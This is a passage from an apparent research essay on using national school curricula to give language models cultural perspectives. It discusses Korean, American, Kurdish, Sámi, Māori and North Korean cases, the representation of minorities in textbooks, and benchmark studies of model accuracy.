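Yoo and colleagues also suggest using KCaQA's different phrasings to check whether a model keeps to the Korean context when the question doesn't name Korea, but they report no results. A model could pass this check by recognising that the question is about Korea and still give a stance from somewhere else. To detect this, the developer could also ask the model what adults in general think. If the model gives the same answer for Koreans and for adults in general, but surveys show that their views differ, then it is presenting general views as Korean ones.

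### Change over time

A model's earlier training may also be out of date. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested how well models represent changes in national values. They used World Values Survey results for 40 countries, each surveyed three or four times between about 1999 and 2023. They asked four models to estimate what share of people would choose each answer to ten of the survey's questions. Each prompt named no country, a country alone, or a country and a year. The researchers placed the survey results and the models' estimates on the same kind of cultural map that Tao and colleagues used.

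When no country was named, the models' estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's latest survey result. Naming the country reduced the distance to between 0.15 and 0.24 units, which is fairly close on a map where the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. But South Korea was among the five countries that the models placed least accurately, and all four models were less accurate at estimating change.

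| Model | Distance from latest survey | Average years behind it | Share of steady change captured | Reversals reproduced, out of 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.177 | 7.0 | 45% | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.193 | 6.0 | 58% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.153 | 4.5 | 56% | 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.238 | 4.7 | 68% | 0 |

The third column shows the age of the survey that each model's undated estimate most resembled, counted back from the latest survey. The fourth gives the median for the ten countries whose values moved steadily in one direction. The models also exaggerated change in the four countries where values had changed little. Naming the year of the latest survey in the prompt hardly improved the estimates.

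Some of the lag in the figures for years behind may be plain inaccuracy. A model can only match the latest survey or fall behind it, so even random errors would produce an average lag above zero. But most of the latest surveys were already several years old by 2026, so the models could be further behind the present than the table shows.

The results on reversals don't have this problem. In six countries, including South Korea, values moved one way and then turned back. Daryani and colleagues counted a model as reproducing a reversal if its answers turned sharply at the right survey and covered at least half the real distance. That happened in four of 24 cases, none of them for South Korea. So a Korean model that falls back on its earlier training may be relying on an especially poor picture of Korean values.

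A curriculum is not obviously more current. South Korea's last two revisions came in 2015 and 2022, and schools are still introducing the second. Japan's education ministry says the textbooks prepared for high schools to use from 2026 follow guidelines from 2018. These intervals are similar to the lags in the study, or longer, though they measure the age of an official text rather than the age of a picture of public opinion.

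A curriculum has a date, so a developer knows how old it is, but the age of a model's other assumptions is hidden and varies by country. A model fine-tuned on a 2022 curriculum could describe the courts as they were in 2022 and family life as it was years earlier, with equal confidence. When the ministry issues a new curriculum, the model will keep following the old one until someone retrains it.

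## Minorities and non-state perspectives in official curricula

Curricula leave out groups of people as well as events, and they can portray a group in a way that its members would object to. It helps to ask separately whether a group appears, how the text portrays it, and whether its members had a say in the text, because a curriculum can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Gellman examined California history textbooks, including one from 1954 that recounts the colonisation of the state without mentioning Native Americans. Its section on the Gold Rush of 1849 describes the population only as approaching 100,000 by the end of the year, as if everyone had just arrived in an empty land. Native Americans appear elsewhere in the book under the heading "Conflict with the Indians", which makes violence by white settlers sound like a fight between equals. Nearly all the textbooks in the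 study used "conflict" in this way. Lengthening the section under that heading would not have made its treatment of Native Americans fairer.

A respectful portrayal of a minority in a textbook doesn't show that the minority had a say in the content. *Two Languages One Country*, a report by the textbook-monitoring group IMPACT-se, describes the textbooks for Türkiye's optional school courses in Kurdish. They introduce Kurdish scholars, poets and artists, such as the film-maker Yılmaz Güney and the singer Şivan Perwer. Like all Turkish textbooks at the time, they also begin with the national anthem, a speech by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and a full-page picture of him. Even if Kurdish authors wrote every lesson, they may not have been free to choose a different opening.

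Who wrote a fair portrayal mostly doesn't matter for facts, since a careful outsider can describe Kurdish poetry or the Gold Rush accurately. It matters for a model's stance, because the case for taking that stance from a curriculum depends on the society having approved the curriculum, and a group that had no part in the approval hasn't approved it. Defenders can answer that minorities vote and send in comments like everyone else, and that losing a vote is different from being excluded. This is a good answer for South Korea's conservative churches, which got some of what they wanted in 2022, but a poor one for the country's foreign residents, who make up about one in twenty of its people and can't vote in national elections.

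### Minorities in Korean textbooks

Researchers have studied Korean textbooks more than the curriculum itself, so their findings show how publishers interpreted it. In *A Study on the Stereotypes of Minority Groups in Textbooks*, Seol (2013) analysed 12 middle school social studies books written for the 2009 curriculum. Ethnic minorities appeared most often, followed by women and people with disabilities. Sexual minorities and conscientious objectors to military service were newly included. Although the range of groups was growing, the books mostly portrayed them as outsiders or as weak, showing them struggling, suffering discrimination, receiving help or causing conflict. Some descriptions of migrant workers and of people who had come to Korea to marry were negative or inaccurate. Seol wanted textbooks to show minorities solving problems too.

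High school textbooks had a similar gap. *A analysis on social minorities contents in 'Society and Culture' textbooks* (2015) examined five books and found that they discussed how individuals and institutions could reduce discrimination but contained little about minorities' own movements. It was less critical than Seol of the choice of groups, because many of the books tried to offer varied examples.

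Lee and Eun (2024), in *Presence of social minorities in high school social studies textbooks*, examined textbooks for the same course from successive curricula since South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s. Women appeared most often throughout, while sexual minorities rarely appeared. The textbooks usually mentioned people with disabilities only in the abstract. Their descriptions of ethnic minorities changed as immigration changed the country, but they did not faithfully represent the demands of rights movements.

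The material on social minorities shrank as governments cut the amount pupils had to learn, although Lee and Eun had reason to expect better because "social minorities" had become an official topic of study. Cuts also removed the May 18 uprising from the 2022 curriculum. They are especially risky for small groups, because taking a few sentences from every topic can remove a group that had only a few to begin with.

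These studies depend on the researchers' own reading of the books, and none covers the textbooks that schools began using in 2025. Teachers often don't add what a textbook leaves out. The education researcher 이 surveyed and interviewed secondary school teachers, who relied on the textbook and avoided controversy when they taught about minorities. They were wary of hurting minority pupils and of provoking pupils who disliked a minority.

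Official policy has similar problems. Cho and Kim (2025), in *Politics of Inclusion and Exclusion*, analysed South Korean policy documents on multicultural education from 2006 to 2024. They found that the documents praise diversity but define "multicultural students" narrowly, favour Western nations in the support they offer, press newcomers to assimilate, and tend to rank cultures. School English lessons may reinforce this ranking. *Cultural and Linguistic Ideology in English Textbooks in Korea* (2024) found that Western cultures and white people dominated 11 textbooks, although the books covered many countries.

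A dataset like KCaQA, with its questions about "our society", could pass the textbooks' point of view on to a model. Suppose a girl in Busan with a Vietnamese mother asks a model trained on the dataset how our society should treat multicultural families. If the training answers resemble the books Seol studied, she will read about what "we" can do to help people like her. Even if the answer is kind and factually correct, it will address her as an outsider in her own country.

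### Counting words in 34 countries

South Korea is not unusual in this. The largest comparison of how textbooks portray women, *Sexist textbooks* (Crawfurd, Saintis-Miller and Todd, 2024), covers 1,255 English-language schoolbooks from 34 countries, not including South Korea. The researchers looked for books on the website of every education ministry in the world and on some other sites. They then counted how often 68 male words, such as "he" and "man", and 68 female words appeared. Male words appeared 178,142 times and female words 82,113 times, so about 32 per cent of the gendered words were female. Women and girls appeared less often than men and boys in 28 of the 34 countries.

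To measure portrayal, the researchers trained a program that represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They could then calculate how far any word leans towards women:

female bias = average similarity to female words − average similarity to male words

"Wedding", "slim" and "cousins" were among the words most strongly associated with women, while "leader", "authority" and "powerful" were among those most strongly associated with men. Women were also more likely to be cooking, and men to be ruling. Counting grammatical subjects would have missed this difference, because female words were the subject of the sentence slightly more often than male ones (70.9 per cent against 70.3). A check for hostile language would also have missed it, because the adjectives and verbs used for women were slightly more positive on average.

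The method makes mistakes, such as counting "he went to the doctor" as a mention of a male doctor. The sample was also limited to books that governments and others had put online, and it doesn't represent every country's schools equally well. But errors like these can hardly explain a gap of more than two to one.

Evidence on ethnic and other minorities comes mostly from a long-running project at Stanford University, whose researchers read textbooks by hand. Bromley, Lerch and Jimenez (2016), in *Education for Global Citizenship Education & Sustainable Development*, summarise its findings, including a study by Luke Terra and Patricia Bromley of 548 secondary social science books from 1950 to 2010. Terra and Bromley recorded whether each book discussed the rights of groups such as women, children, immigrants, indigenous peoples and workers, and whether it described them as victims of discrimination.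 Both became more common in every region. However, coverage of workers and their unions declined over time relative to coverage of women and of ethnic and cultural groups, and gay and lesbian people got very little attention.

Bromley and colleagues acknowledge that the project mostly measured whether books discuss an issue, because coders find it harder to agree on how the books discuss it. How they discuss it can matter a lot. Bromley and colleagues cite a study of Polish textbooks that increasingly presented the Holocaust as a violation of human rights, but whose exercises asked pupils to imagine themselves as Polish prisoners and not as Jewish or Roma ones. Another study found that Indian books increasingly described women as marginalised, but often had a male reformer come to their aid.

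Textbooks also contain little about how groups won their rights. *Individual and Collective Social Justice Education* (Skinner and Bromley, 2019) examined 556 textbooks from 80 countries and found much less emphasis on social movements than on human rights. When the books did discuss movements, they seemed to treat them as history, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education's account of the study. A pupil could easily conclude that governments granted rights without pressure and that nobody is still campaigning for more. The Korean studies found much the same gap.

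A state's insecurity may affect what its textbooks include. For *Legitimacy and the Contingent Diffusion of World Culture*, Bromley (2014) studied 501 high school textbooks from 67 countries, published between 1970 and 2008. About 29 per cent discussed the rights of ethnic or racial minorities, 15 per cent those of indigenous peoples, and 14 per cent those of immigrants or refugees. Discussion of these rights grew more slowly in countries with unstable governments and in countries with many ethnic and language groups. In the ethnically mixed countries, however, discussion of human rights in general grew faster than elsewhere.

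Bromley's explanation is that a government can endorse everyone's human rights without admitting that its nation contains several peoples, but has to admit this when it names a minority's rights. If so, official curricula will often be weakest as guides to minority rights in the countries with the most minorities. A developer who saw "human rights" throughout such a curriculum could easily think it covered minority rights.

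### Textbooks outside the American public system

Some large, well-organised communities are not represented in any government's curriculum. The United States has no national curriculum, but each state sets standards for its public schools, and many conservative Christian families prefer schools or home lessons that don't follow them. *Separation of Church and State Curricula* (Adukia and Harrison, 2026) compared 261 third- and fifth-grade textbooks from 1980 to 2022. Some were for public schools in California and Texas, and the rest came from three conservative Christian publishers popular with private schools and home-schooling families. GPT-4 identified the topics and values on each page, another AI model described the pictures, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

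The table shows the percentage of pages that contained each kind of value.

| Values and subject | Christian publishers | California | Texas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religious values, reading | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Religious values, science | 2.1 | almost none | almost none |
| Religious values, social studies | 15.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Character values, such as caring and obedience, reading | 71 | 59 | 55 |

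California and Texas are supposed to be political opposites, but their books were much more like each other than like the Christian ones. Adukia and Harrison explain this by the way publishers work. A big publisher writes one national edition and changes it for a particular state only if the extra sales justify the cost. If changes are expensive enough, the national edition will satisfy:

A ⊇ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) \ (B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ …)

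The national edition of a textbook includes every topic that at least one state requires and no state bans. A large state can therefore add a topic to other states' textbooks or keep one out.

When one state revised its standards, its next textbooks used 16 more words from the new standards per 1,000 words of text. The other state's next textbooks used 2.3 more, although its own standards hadn't changed.

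The evidence for the second effect is thinner but more relevant to minorities. Only two of the roughly 88,000 pages discussed gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people. One is in a California book and profiles the politician Harvey Milk, the tennis player Billie Jean King and the transgender activist Chaz Bono. California had never banned the subject, but no such page appeared until after a 2011 law required schools to teach it. The Texas books had no such page. The other page, the only one in the Christian books, describes the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling for gay marriage as a threat to religious liberty and mentions Christian bakers and florists who were sued.

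Families choose the Christian books and often pay for them, which gives the books a kind of authority that official textbooks lack. The books also match the beliefs of their likely readers fairly well. In survey data, Americans who attend religious services at least weekly valued obedience in children more, and thinking for oneself less, than Californians or Texans did. The books would be among the best sources for a developer who wanted a model to report what these families teach their children.

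Some of the books tell pupils that evolution is false, and a community's sincere agreement doesn't make that a reasonable view for a model to assert. The books also underrepresent some groups. In their reading lessons, 41 per cent of gendered words refer to women, compared with nearly half in the public school books, and their pictures show fewer Black people. Replacing the state's curriculum with a community's own can therefore leave other groups underrepresented.

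### The Kurds

The Christian families can at least vote for their state's legislature. The Kurds, who number 30 million or more and live mainly in Türkiye, Iran, Iraq and Syria, have no state of their own, and the majority in each country has usually decided what schools teach about them.

Schools in Türkiye long ignored Kurdish identity. In *Turkish Staatsvolk vs. Kurdish identity*, Cohen Yanarocak studied civics, history and national security textbooks from 1924 to 2002 and concluded that between 1980 and 2002 the state went further and actively denied that Kurdish identity existed. A developer who had trained a model on those books would have taught it that one of the country's largest peoples did not exist.

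Things have improved since, within limits. The number of pupils taking optional courses in Kurmanji, the main Kurdish dialect in Türkiye, rose from 21,559 in 2023–24 to 30,862 in 2024–25, according to Kurdistan24's *Kurdish Language Demand Surges in Türkiye's Schools*. But the education minister ruled out teaching other subjects in Kurdish. The history course also now counts more peoples as Turkic. Çayır (2026), in *Reimagining Civilization and Nationhood through Education*, found that a ninth-grade textbook for the 2024 curriculum includes Bulgarians and Hungarians, among others.

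During Syria's civil war, Kurds governed much of the north-east, and their administration taught children in Kurdish from its own textbooks. The government in Damascus has since retaken control, and the Kurds have recently lost their separate schools. Under Decree No. 13 of 2026, the government allows Kurdish in state schools to promote diversity "within an inclusive national identity", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Kurdish language officially enters Syrian schools for the first time*.

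Accounts of Syria's new rules on teaching Kurdish differ. In an article for the state news agency, *Kürtçe İlk Kez Suriye Okullarında* ("Kurdish in Syrian schools for the first time"), Knesawi (2026) describes an optional subject taught two hours a week. Rudaw's *Syria makes Kurdish mandatory subject in Rojava schools, ends full-Kurdish education* reports that it is compulsory in the Kurdish areas. Different rules for different regions might explain this. In September, Kurds welcomed permission to teach some subjects in Kurdish but still wanted a curriculum entirely in the language, Qereman (2026) reported for Reuters in *Syrian Kurds aim to preserve Kurdish schooling as Damascus reasserts authority*. By late October, pupils and parents in one rural area were rejecting a cut to three Kurdish lessons a week, according to ANHA's *Students, parents in Alyan reject limits on Kurdish Education*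 (2026).

Kurdish entered Syria's official curriculum for the first time in 2026. But Kurds in the north-east have lost most of their say over what their children learn, and that seems to matter more to many of them. A researcher who only counted mentions would record the year as a good one for Kurds and miss this loss.

Iraq's Kurdistan Region comes closest to having an official Kurdish curriculum, because its elected government runs its own education ministry. But Kurds in Türkiye and Syria have never voted for that government. If a man in the Turkish city of Diyarbakır asks a model whether Kurds should govern themselves, an answer based on Türkiye's curriculum will reflect the views of a state that has fought Kurdish rebels for decades, while one based on the Kurdistan Region's will reflect the views of people who already govern themselves in Iraq. A model could report both views, along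 with the positions of the Kurdish parties in Türkiye, which disagree with each other.

### Diasporas

A diaspora can have two official curricula and little say in either. About seven million people of Korean descent live outside Korea. Many of those in Kazakhstan descend from families that Stalin deported from the Soviet Far East in 1937, and most grew up speaking Russian. South Korean history lessons concentrate on the peninsula, and Kazakhstan's on the Kazakhs. Even if both cover the deportation, students can't learn much from either about what it means to be Korean in Almaty today.

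Moving to South Korea doesn't necessarily help. The woman from Yanbian who now works in Seoul is one of the Chinese citizens of Korean descent who make up the country's largest group of foreign residents. Korean textbooks may present her as a fellow Korean in a history chapter and as a migrant worker in a chapter on minorities. Seol found that migrant workers were one of the groups stereotyped.

### Curricula that minorities write

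One remedy is for a minority to write an official curriculum itself. Norway has partly done this for the Sámi, the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, after about a century of using schools to make them speak Norwegian. In 1997 it introduced a separate Sámi curriculum for schools in the districts it defines as Sámi. The present version, from 2020, has the same status as the ordinary curriculum. The Sámi Parliament, which Sámi voters elect, sets the curriculum for the Sámi languages and a few special subjects, such as reindeer herding, within the ministry's limits on time and money. It helps draft the curriculum for other subjects, but the ministry decides. The ordinary curriculum also requires all pupils in Norway to learn about the Sámi. This matters because many Sámi children live outside those districts, and their Norwegian classmates would otherwise learn little about them.

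Māori parents in New Zealand opened the first school of a new Māori-language movement in 1985 without government support, and the law recognised such schools four years later. Since 2008, schools that teach mainly in Māori have had their own national curriculum, *Te Marautanga o Aotearoa*. Māori educators wrote it in Māori, and it isn't a translation of the English-language curriculum. But most Māori pupils attend English-language schools and follow the English-language curriculum.

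Both curricula still depend on the majority. The New Zealand ministry has been replacing *Te Marautanga* in stages and published drafts of a new version in 2025. That November, parliament removed school boards' legal duty to give effect to the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The change left the Māori-language curriculum in place, but it shows how quickly a majority can alter the rules around such a curriculum. In Norway, the right to lessons in Sámi is harder to use where schools can't find teachers or textbooks.

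Critics of separate curricula worry that children who learn different accounts of their country will find it harder to live together as citizens. Supporters can point out that Sámi pupils also learn what other Norwegian pupils learn, and that the old common curriculum united people mainly by requiring the Sámi to give up their language. This reply is convincing for Norway, but it might be less so in a country where a minority's curriculum taught hostility to its neighbours.

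For a developer, such a curriculum is much better evidence of what a minority wants to pass on than the chapter about it in the majority's curriculum. But a method like CuCu, in which other models write the answers, would lose much of the benefit. Models are trained on far less text in Sámi or Māori than in Norwegian or English, so they would probably fill the gaps with what outsiders have written about these peoples. The community may also refuse to take part, and its say in the curriculum includes some say over who may train on it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, built its own speech recognition system from hundreds of hours of speech it had collected, but declined to sell the recordings to outside companies.

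### Dissenters within the group

Even a curriculum written by a minority's own representatives can leave out some of its members. Only people who have registered as Sámi can vote for the Sámi Parliament, and some families on the coast stopped calling themselves Sámi generations ago, under pressure whose effects the new curriculum is meant to undo. Most Sámi don't herd reindeer, although outsiders often treat herding as the whole of Sámi culture. In New Zealand, Māori-language schools that follow *Te Aho Matua*, the movement's founding statement, have one national organisation, and those that give priority to their own tribe's traditions have another. A developer who asks for the Māori view of what to teach can therefore get different answers depending on which organisation they contact.

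Rival Kurdish parties objected to the textbooks of the Kurdish-led administration in Syria, which drew on the ideas of Abdullah Öcalan, the founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. In 2018 the administration closed several Syriac Christian schools that refused to use its curriculum. Although the Kurds had no state, the administration was using state-like powers on a smaller minority, much as states had used them on the Kurds.

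Susan Moller Okin's warning about spokesmen also applies here, and no official document can fully meet it, because somebody has to sign the document. A developer can look for dissenters in novels, court cases, oral histories and interviews with people who have left the community, but outsiders tend to like dissenters who agree with them. An American company could fill a dataset with the views of a few secular young Kurds in Berlin because its staff in California find them sensible, and believe it had represented the Kurds more fully than their own schools did. When a model's answer includes a dissenting view, it should also include how common that view is within the group, or a note that nobody has done a survey, which is the case for most small peoples.

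## Several curricula in one country and shared cultures across borders

*From National Curricula to Cultural Awareness* acknowledges that South Korea is one of the easiest countries in which to use a state's curriculum to represent a culture. The method is feasible there because the borders of a "compact nation-state" closely match those of the culture, but it would face challenges in a country that spans several cultural regions. The paper also warns developers that some countries have no single curriculum.

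Its list of countries with published curricula illustrates the problem. The link for the United Kingdom leads to England's curriculum, although Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each have their own. The list also includes India and Bangladesh, which both have Bengali speakers. Rabindranath Tagore wrote both national anthems, but pupils in Kolkata and Dhaka learn different histories. In Dhaka, the history taught also changes with the government. After Sheikh Hasina lost power in 2024, new textbooks named a different man as the one who declared independence in 1971. Anyone using curricula to build a model for Bengali culture would have to choose between the two countries' versions, and between versions from different governments.

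### Moving Korean questions to other countries

Three of Yoo and colleagues' team, all native Korean speakers, sorted the 158 learning outcomes behind KCaQA by how easily the questions could be adapted to another country.

| Label | What the question needs | Learning outcomes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simply transferred | Careful translation only | 118 | 75% |
| Target modified | New names and expressions | 35 | 22% |
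| Sample removed | Nothing would make it fit | 5 | 3% |

The three agreed closely, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. All five unusable outcomes concern North Korea. The researchers conclude that most of the questions and learning outcomes could be transferred to other cultures with minimal effort.

That may be true of the questions, but the same question can need a different answer in another country. For example, KCaQA includes a question on why the separation of powers matters in South Korea. A translator could replace "South Korea" with "France" with little trouble. "China" would fit the sentence just as well, but China's leaders reject the separation of powers as a Western model, so an answer faithful to China's curriculum would have to dispute the question's premise. The labels show whether a topic makes sense in another country, but not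 what stance people there would take on it, and that stance was the reason for using a curriculum in the first place.

Nobody from another country took part, so the high agreement shows only that three Koreans applied the labels in the same way. It doesn't show that an Indian or a Nigerian teacher would accept the results. A list of Korean topics also leaves out issues that matter in other countries, so however well the 158 outcomes translate, none will produce a question about caste in India or slavery in the United States.

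A developer could avoid the second problem by starting from the other country's own curriculum, which is how the researchers intend CuCu to spread. The transfer test would then be mostly irrelevant, because it concerns questions that already exist for Korea.

### One heritage and two states

The five outcomes that wouldn't transfer concern the one place where South Korea's borders clearly don't match its culture. North and South Koreans share a language, an alphabet and most of their history before 1945. In 2018 the two governments registered traditional Korean wrestling with UNESCO as joint heritage. But they can differ over what they share, as with the alphabet, which the South celebrates in October and the North in January.

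KCaQA draws on South Korea's curriculum but not North Korea's, and the South's curriculum takes a position on the North. South Korea's 2022 social studies curriculum, in its overview of middle school geography, divides "our country" into central, southern and northern regions, the last of which is North Korea. Primary pupils learn about efforts towards peaceful reunification, and older ones about the future of a unified territory. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, gave up the aim of reunification at the end of 2023. A model that treats reunification as the shared hope of Koreans would therefore be stating the South's official view.

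Adding the North's curriculum would not necessarily make a model better at representing North Koreans. *North or South?* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 675 multiple-choice questions about matters such as health care, religion and legal punishment. Each question had one correct answer from a South Korean perspective and another from a North Korean one. For the North, the researchers counted the documented experience of ordinary residents as correct and usually put the official account among the wrong options. For example, if the law promises free treatment but patients have to pay in practice, a model that answers that treatment is free would be marked wrong. A model trained on North Korea's textbooks would probably do badly on this test.

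The choice is easy to defend, since the official account describes many things that don't happen. But it means the "North Korean perspective" comes from three South Korean publications and two people who left the North. Park and colleagues acknowledge that defectors' memories may be selective and that their experiences vary by region and class. Nobody can run an independent survey in North Korea to check their accounts.

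The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the models. The last column shows the results when the researchers also told the model to answer as a citizen born and raised in North Korea.

| Model | Southern perspective | Northern perspective | Northern, as a citizen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 (United States) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (China) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
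| HCX-007 (South Korea) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

Asking for a citizen's point of view mostly made the answers worse. For the Northern perspective, it corrected 169 wrong answers but made 873 right ones wrong, and in nearly three quarters of those 873 cases the model switched to the Southern answer. The two South Korean models had no advantage. Northern wording doesn't explain the gap, because the average model did almost as well on science questions in Northern wording (0.38) as in Southern (0.40). The models knew much less about the North's own institutions and ideas. On 382 questions from North Korean materials, the best model, GPT-5.5, gave the exact term 42 per cent of the time, or 57 per cent when reviewers also accepted other names for the same thing. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step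 reasoning where they could, so all these scores are probably lower than they would be in normal use.

A model's accuracy can also depend on the language of the question. *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives* (Cho, Cho and Seo, 2025), co-written by Won Ik Cho, who later helped design CuCu, tested several models on 13 claims about North Korea in English, Chinese and Korean. Seven were false rumours that the press had spread widely and seldom corrected, such as the story that Kim Jong Un had his uncle thrown to starving dogs. The other six were little-known claims, such as the claim that the country has a hidden market economy. The researchers asked about each claim five times and counted how often the model judged it correctly. Claude 3 Sonnet was right 75 per cent of the time in English, 72 per cent in Korean and 57 per cent in Chinese. GPT-3.5 scored 57, 45 and 55 per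 cent respectively. Alibaba's Qwen, tested only in Chinese, scored 78 per cent, higher than any other model in any language.

The exact figures mean little now, because each of the 13 claims is worth almost eight percentage points and the researchers ran the tests in March 2024. The study also measures facts, not stances. Developers often try to fix a model's errors about a community by asking the community, and Cho and colleagues make the more lasting point that this is nearly impossible with ordinary North Koreans.

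### Nine American states

Each American state sets its own standards for what pupils should learn. In *Large Language Models in K-12 Education*, Korver, Lazovich and Reda (2026) studied whether chatbots' answers about American history match those standards. They considered only the fifteen states whose standards had earned at least a B from the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, because lower-rated standards had too little detail. From these they chose three states that usually vote Democratic (California, Maryland and New York), three that usually vote Republican (Alabama, Tennessee and Texas) and three that have swung between the parties (Florida, Georgia and Michigan).

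The researchers used Meta's Llama-3.3-70B to describe what each state emphasised in the passages on various topics. A clustering program then grouped states with similar descriptions. The researchers kept five topics on which the states differed: the secession crisis that led to the Civil War, westward expansion, the Industrial Revolution, the Vietnam War and the First World War. For each topic, Llama wrote a question for sorting any text into one of three groups. On secession, a text can present slavery as the central cause, emphasise states' rights or other causes, or take a mixed position.

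The researchers then asked versions of Grok, GPT and Gemini for help with history homework, and Llama sorted the answers in the same way. On each topic, an answer scores 1 with every state in its own group. It scores 0.5 if either the answer or the state is in the middle group and the other is at one end, and 0 if they are at opposite ends. The match between a model and a state is in effect the average over the five topics:

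alignment = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5

A model that agrees with a state on two topics, partly agrees on two and takes the opposite position on one scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) / 5 = 0.6. The rule favours caution, because a model that took the middle position on every topic would score at least 0.5 with every state.

Without any hint about where the pupil lived, all the models were closest to Florida and further from Texas, New York and Georgia. A state's politics didn't predict the match, since Texas and New York vote for different parties and the models were relatively far from both.

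The researchers tried three ways of steering a model towards a particular state:

- The pupil mentions it, as in "I am a student from Florida".
- A hidden instruction tells the model to follow the standards of the pupil's home state.
- The model gets the same instruction along with relevant passages from the standards.

GPT-4 barely changed under any of these, except on secession. When the researchers steered it towards Alabama, Tennessee, Texas or Georgia, it stopped presenting slavery as the main cause and gave more room to other political and economic causes, which brought it closer to those states' standards. It made the same change for Florida, apparently because Florida is a southern state that has recently voted Republican, but Llama had classified Florida's standards as treating slavery as central. GPT-4's score on that topic therefore fell from 1 to 0.5, which lowered its overall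 match with Florida by 0.1.

The instruction may be partly to blame, because it asks for answers in line with the state's standards "and ideology". A model that takes into account how the state votes is arguably following that instruction.

Giving a model the text of a state's standards helped in some cases. With the instruction alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer for the Florida pupil listed Lincoln's election and states' rights before slavery, and Llama rated the answer mixed. Given Florida's standards, Gemini described slavery as the central and most important cause. But given Alabama's standards on the Industrial Revolution, it wrote about crowded tenements and uncollected rubbish, while Llama judged that Alabama emphasises progress. Grok 4 followed Alabama more closely and even mentioned Realism and Impressionism, which are odd topics for American history homework. The Alabama passage is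 about cities in "the Western World" and probably belongs to a world history course, so Grok may have matched the state's standards by following a passage from the wrong course.

The study's main weakness is that all of these results depend on Llama's judgement. Florida's standards list the causes of the Civil War as "sectionalism, slavery, states' rights, balance of power in the Senate" and then have pupils analyse the role of slavery. A history teacher could reasonably call that position mixed. If it is mixed, GPT-4's change moved it towards Florida, from 0.5 to 1, and the study's best example shows the opposite of what it seems to show. Llama also classified California's standards on westward expansion as taking the nation's side, which is doubtful because the passage describes American attitudes of "racial and political superiority" towards Native Americans and Mexico.

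Korver and colleagues repeated the sorting until it was stable and reviewed the groups by hand. They also left Llama models out of the test so that Llama wouldn't be used to evaluate its own output. But a stable result shows only that Llama's sorting is consistent, and they report no comparison with history teachers or a second model. Models quite plausibly guess a state's curriculum from the state's reputation, but the Florida case is weak evidence that they do.

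The score also treats any match with a state's curriculum as a success, which is hard to accept when the subject is secession. When Mississippi left the Union in 1861, its convention declared that its position was "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery", and historians overwhelmingly regard slavery as the central cause. A model scores higher if it plays this down for pupils in Texas, even though its account is less accurate. Texas can decide how many lessons to spend on the Civil War, but the reason Mississippi seceded is a matter of historical fact.

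A defender of state standards could point out that a pupil in Texas has to sit Texas's tests and could lose marks if her homework helper ignores the state's standards. That is a good reason for a model to know the standards and explain what they require, but not to adopt their emphasis as its own view. The differences between state standards may also be larger than the differences in what children learn, since the textbooks for Texas and California are so similar.

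### The islets of Dokdo and Takeshima

American states differ over emphasis, but South Korea and Japan teach contradictory answers about who owns a group of islets. South Korea calls them Dokdo and keeps a small police detachment there. Japan calls them Takeshima and has repeated its claim in every annual defence white paper since 2005. South Korea protested the latest one in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea protests Japan's continued territorial claims to disputed islets* (2026).

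The two governments have also responded to each other through their schools. The fullest account in English is Fujii's *Handling of the Takeshima Issue in South Korea's Social Studies Curriculum*, which has a second part on the website of Japan's Cabinet Secretariat. Fujii advises Shimane, the Japanese prefecture that claims the islets, and so is hardly neutral, but Korean research confirms the main changes of 2022.

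| Year | Japan | South Korea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2008 | A guide for teachers says to mention that the two countries' claims differ | |
| 2010–11 | | The islets enter history lessons, then primary school |
| 2014 | The guide calls them Japanese territory under illegal occupation | |
| 2015 | | The curriculum uses "inherent territory" six times, and pupils practise refuting Japan's claims |
| 2017–18 | Binding guidelines call them Japanese territory at every level of school | The curriculum shortens its passages |
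| 2022 | | "Inherent territory" disappears, and a geography course warns against anti-Japanese feeling |

The 2017 change mattered because it put the claim in guidelines that are legally binding, which the earlier guides were not (The Japan Times, 2017). Fujii thinks that South Korea's 2010 additions were a response to Japan's 2008 guide. If so, the passages on the islets partly record a diplomatic exchange and are poor evidence of what either society would teach its children if it weren't responding to the other.

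Each government also argues that there is no dispute over the islands it controls. Japan's guidelines say that no territorial issue exists over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. South Korea says the same about Dokdo, and Fujii thinks this is why its 2015 curriculum dropped the phrase "territorial issues including Dokdo". A model that followed both curricula would have to accept this argument for the Senkakus and reject it for Dokdo when answering in Japanese, then accept it for Dokdo when answering in Korean.

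South Koreans disagree about how schools should teach Dokdo, even though nearly all of them agree that it belongs to South Korea. *2022 개정 교육과정 사회과 지리 영역의 개발과 독도 기술의 특징* (2024), a study of the new geography curriculum, attributes the curriculum's softer wording on Dokdo partly to the Yoon government's wish for better relations with Japan. *2022 개정교육과정 지리 과목의 독도 내용 기술 분석* (2024) objects that one course now covers Dokdo under "territorial conflict" with Japan, and calls for a correction. *2022 개정 교육과정에 따른 독도 교육의 변화와 과제* (2024) raises the concern that South Korea's curriculum gives Dokdo less space just as Japan's textbooks are pressing Japan's claim to it.

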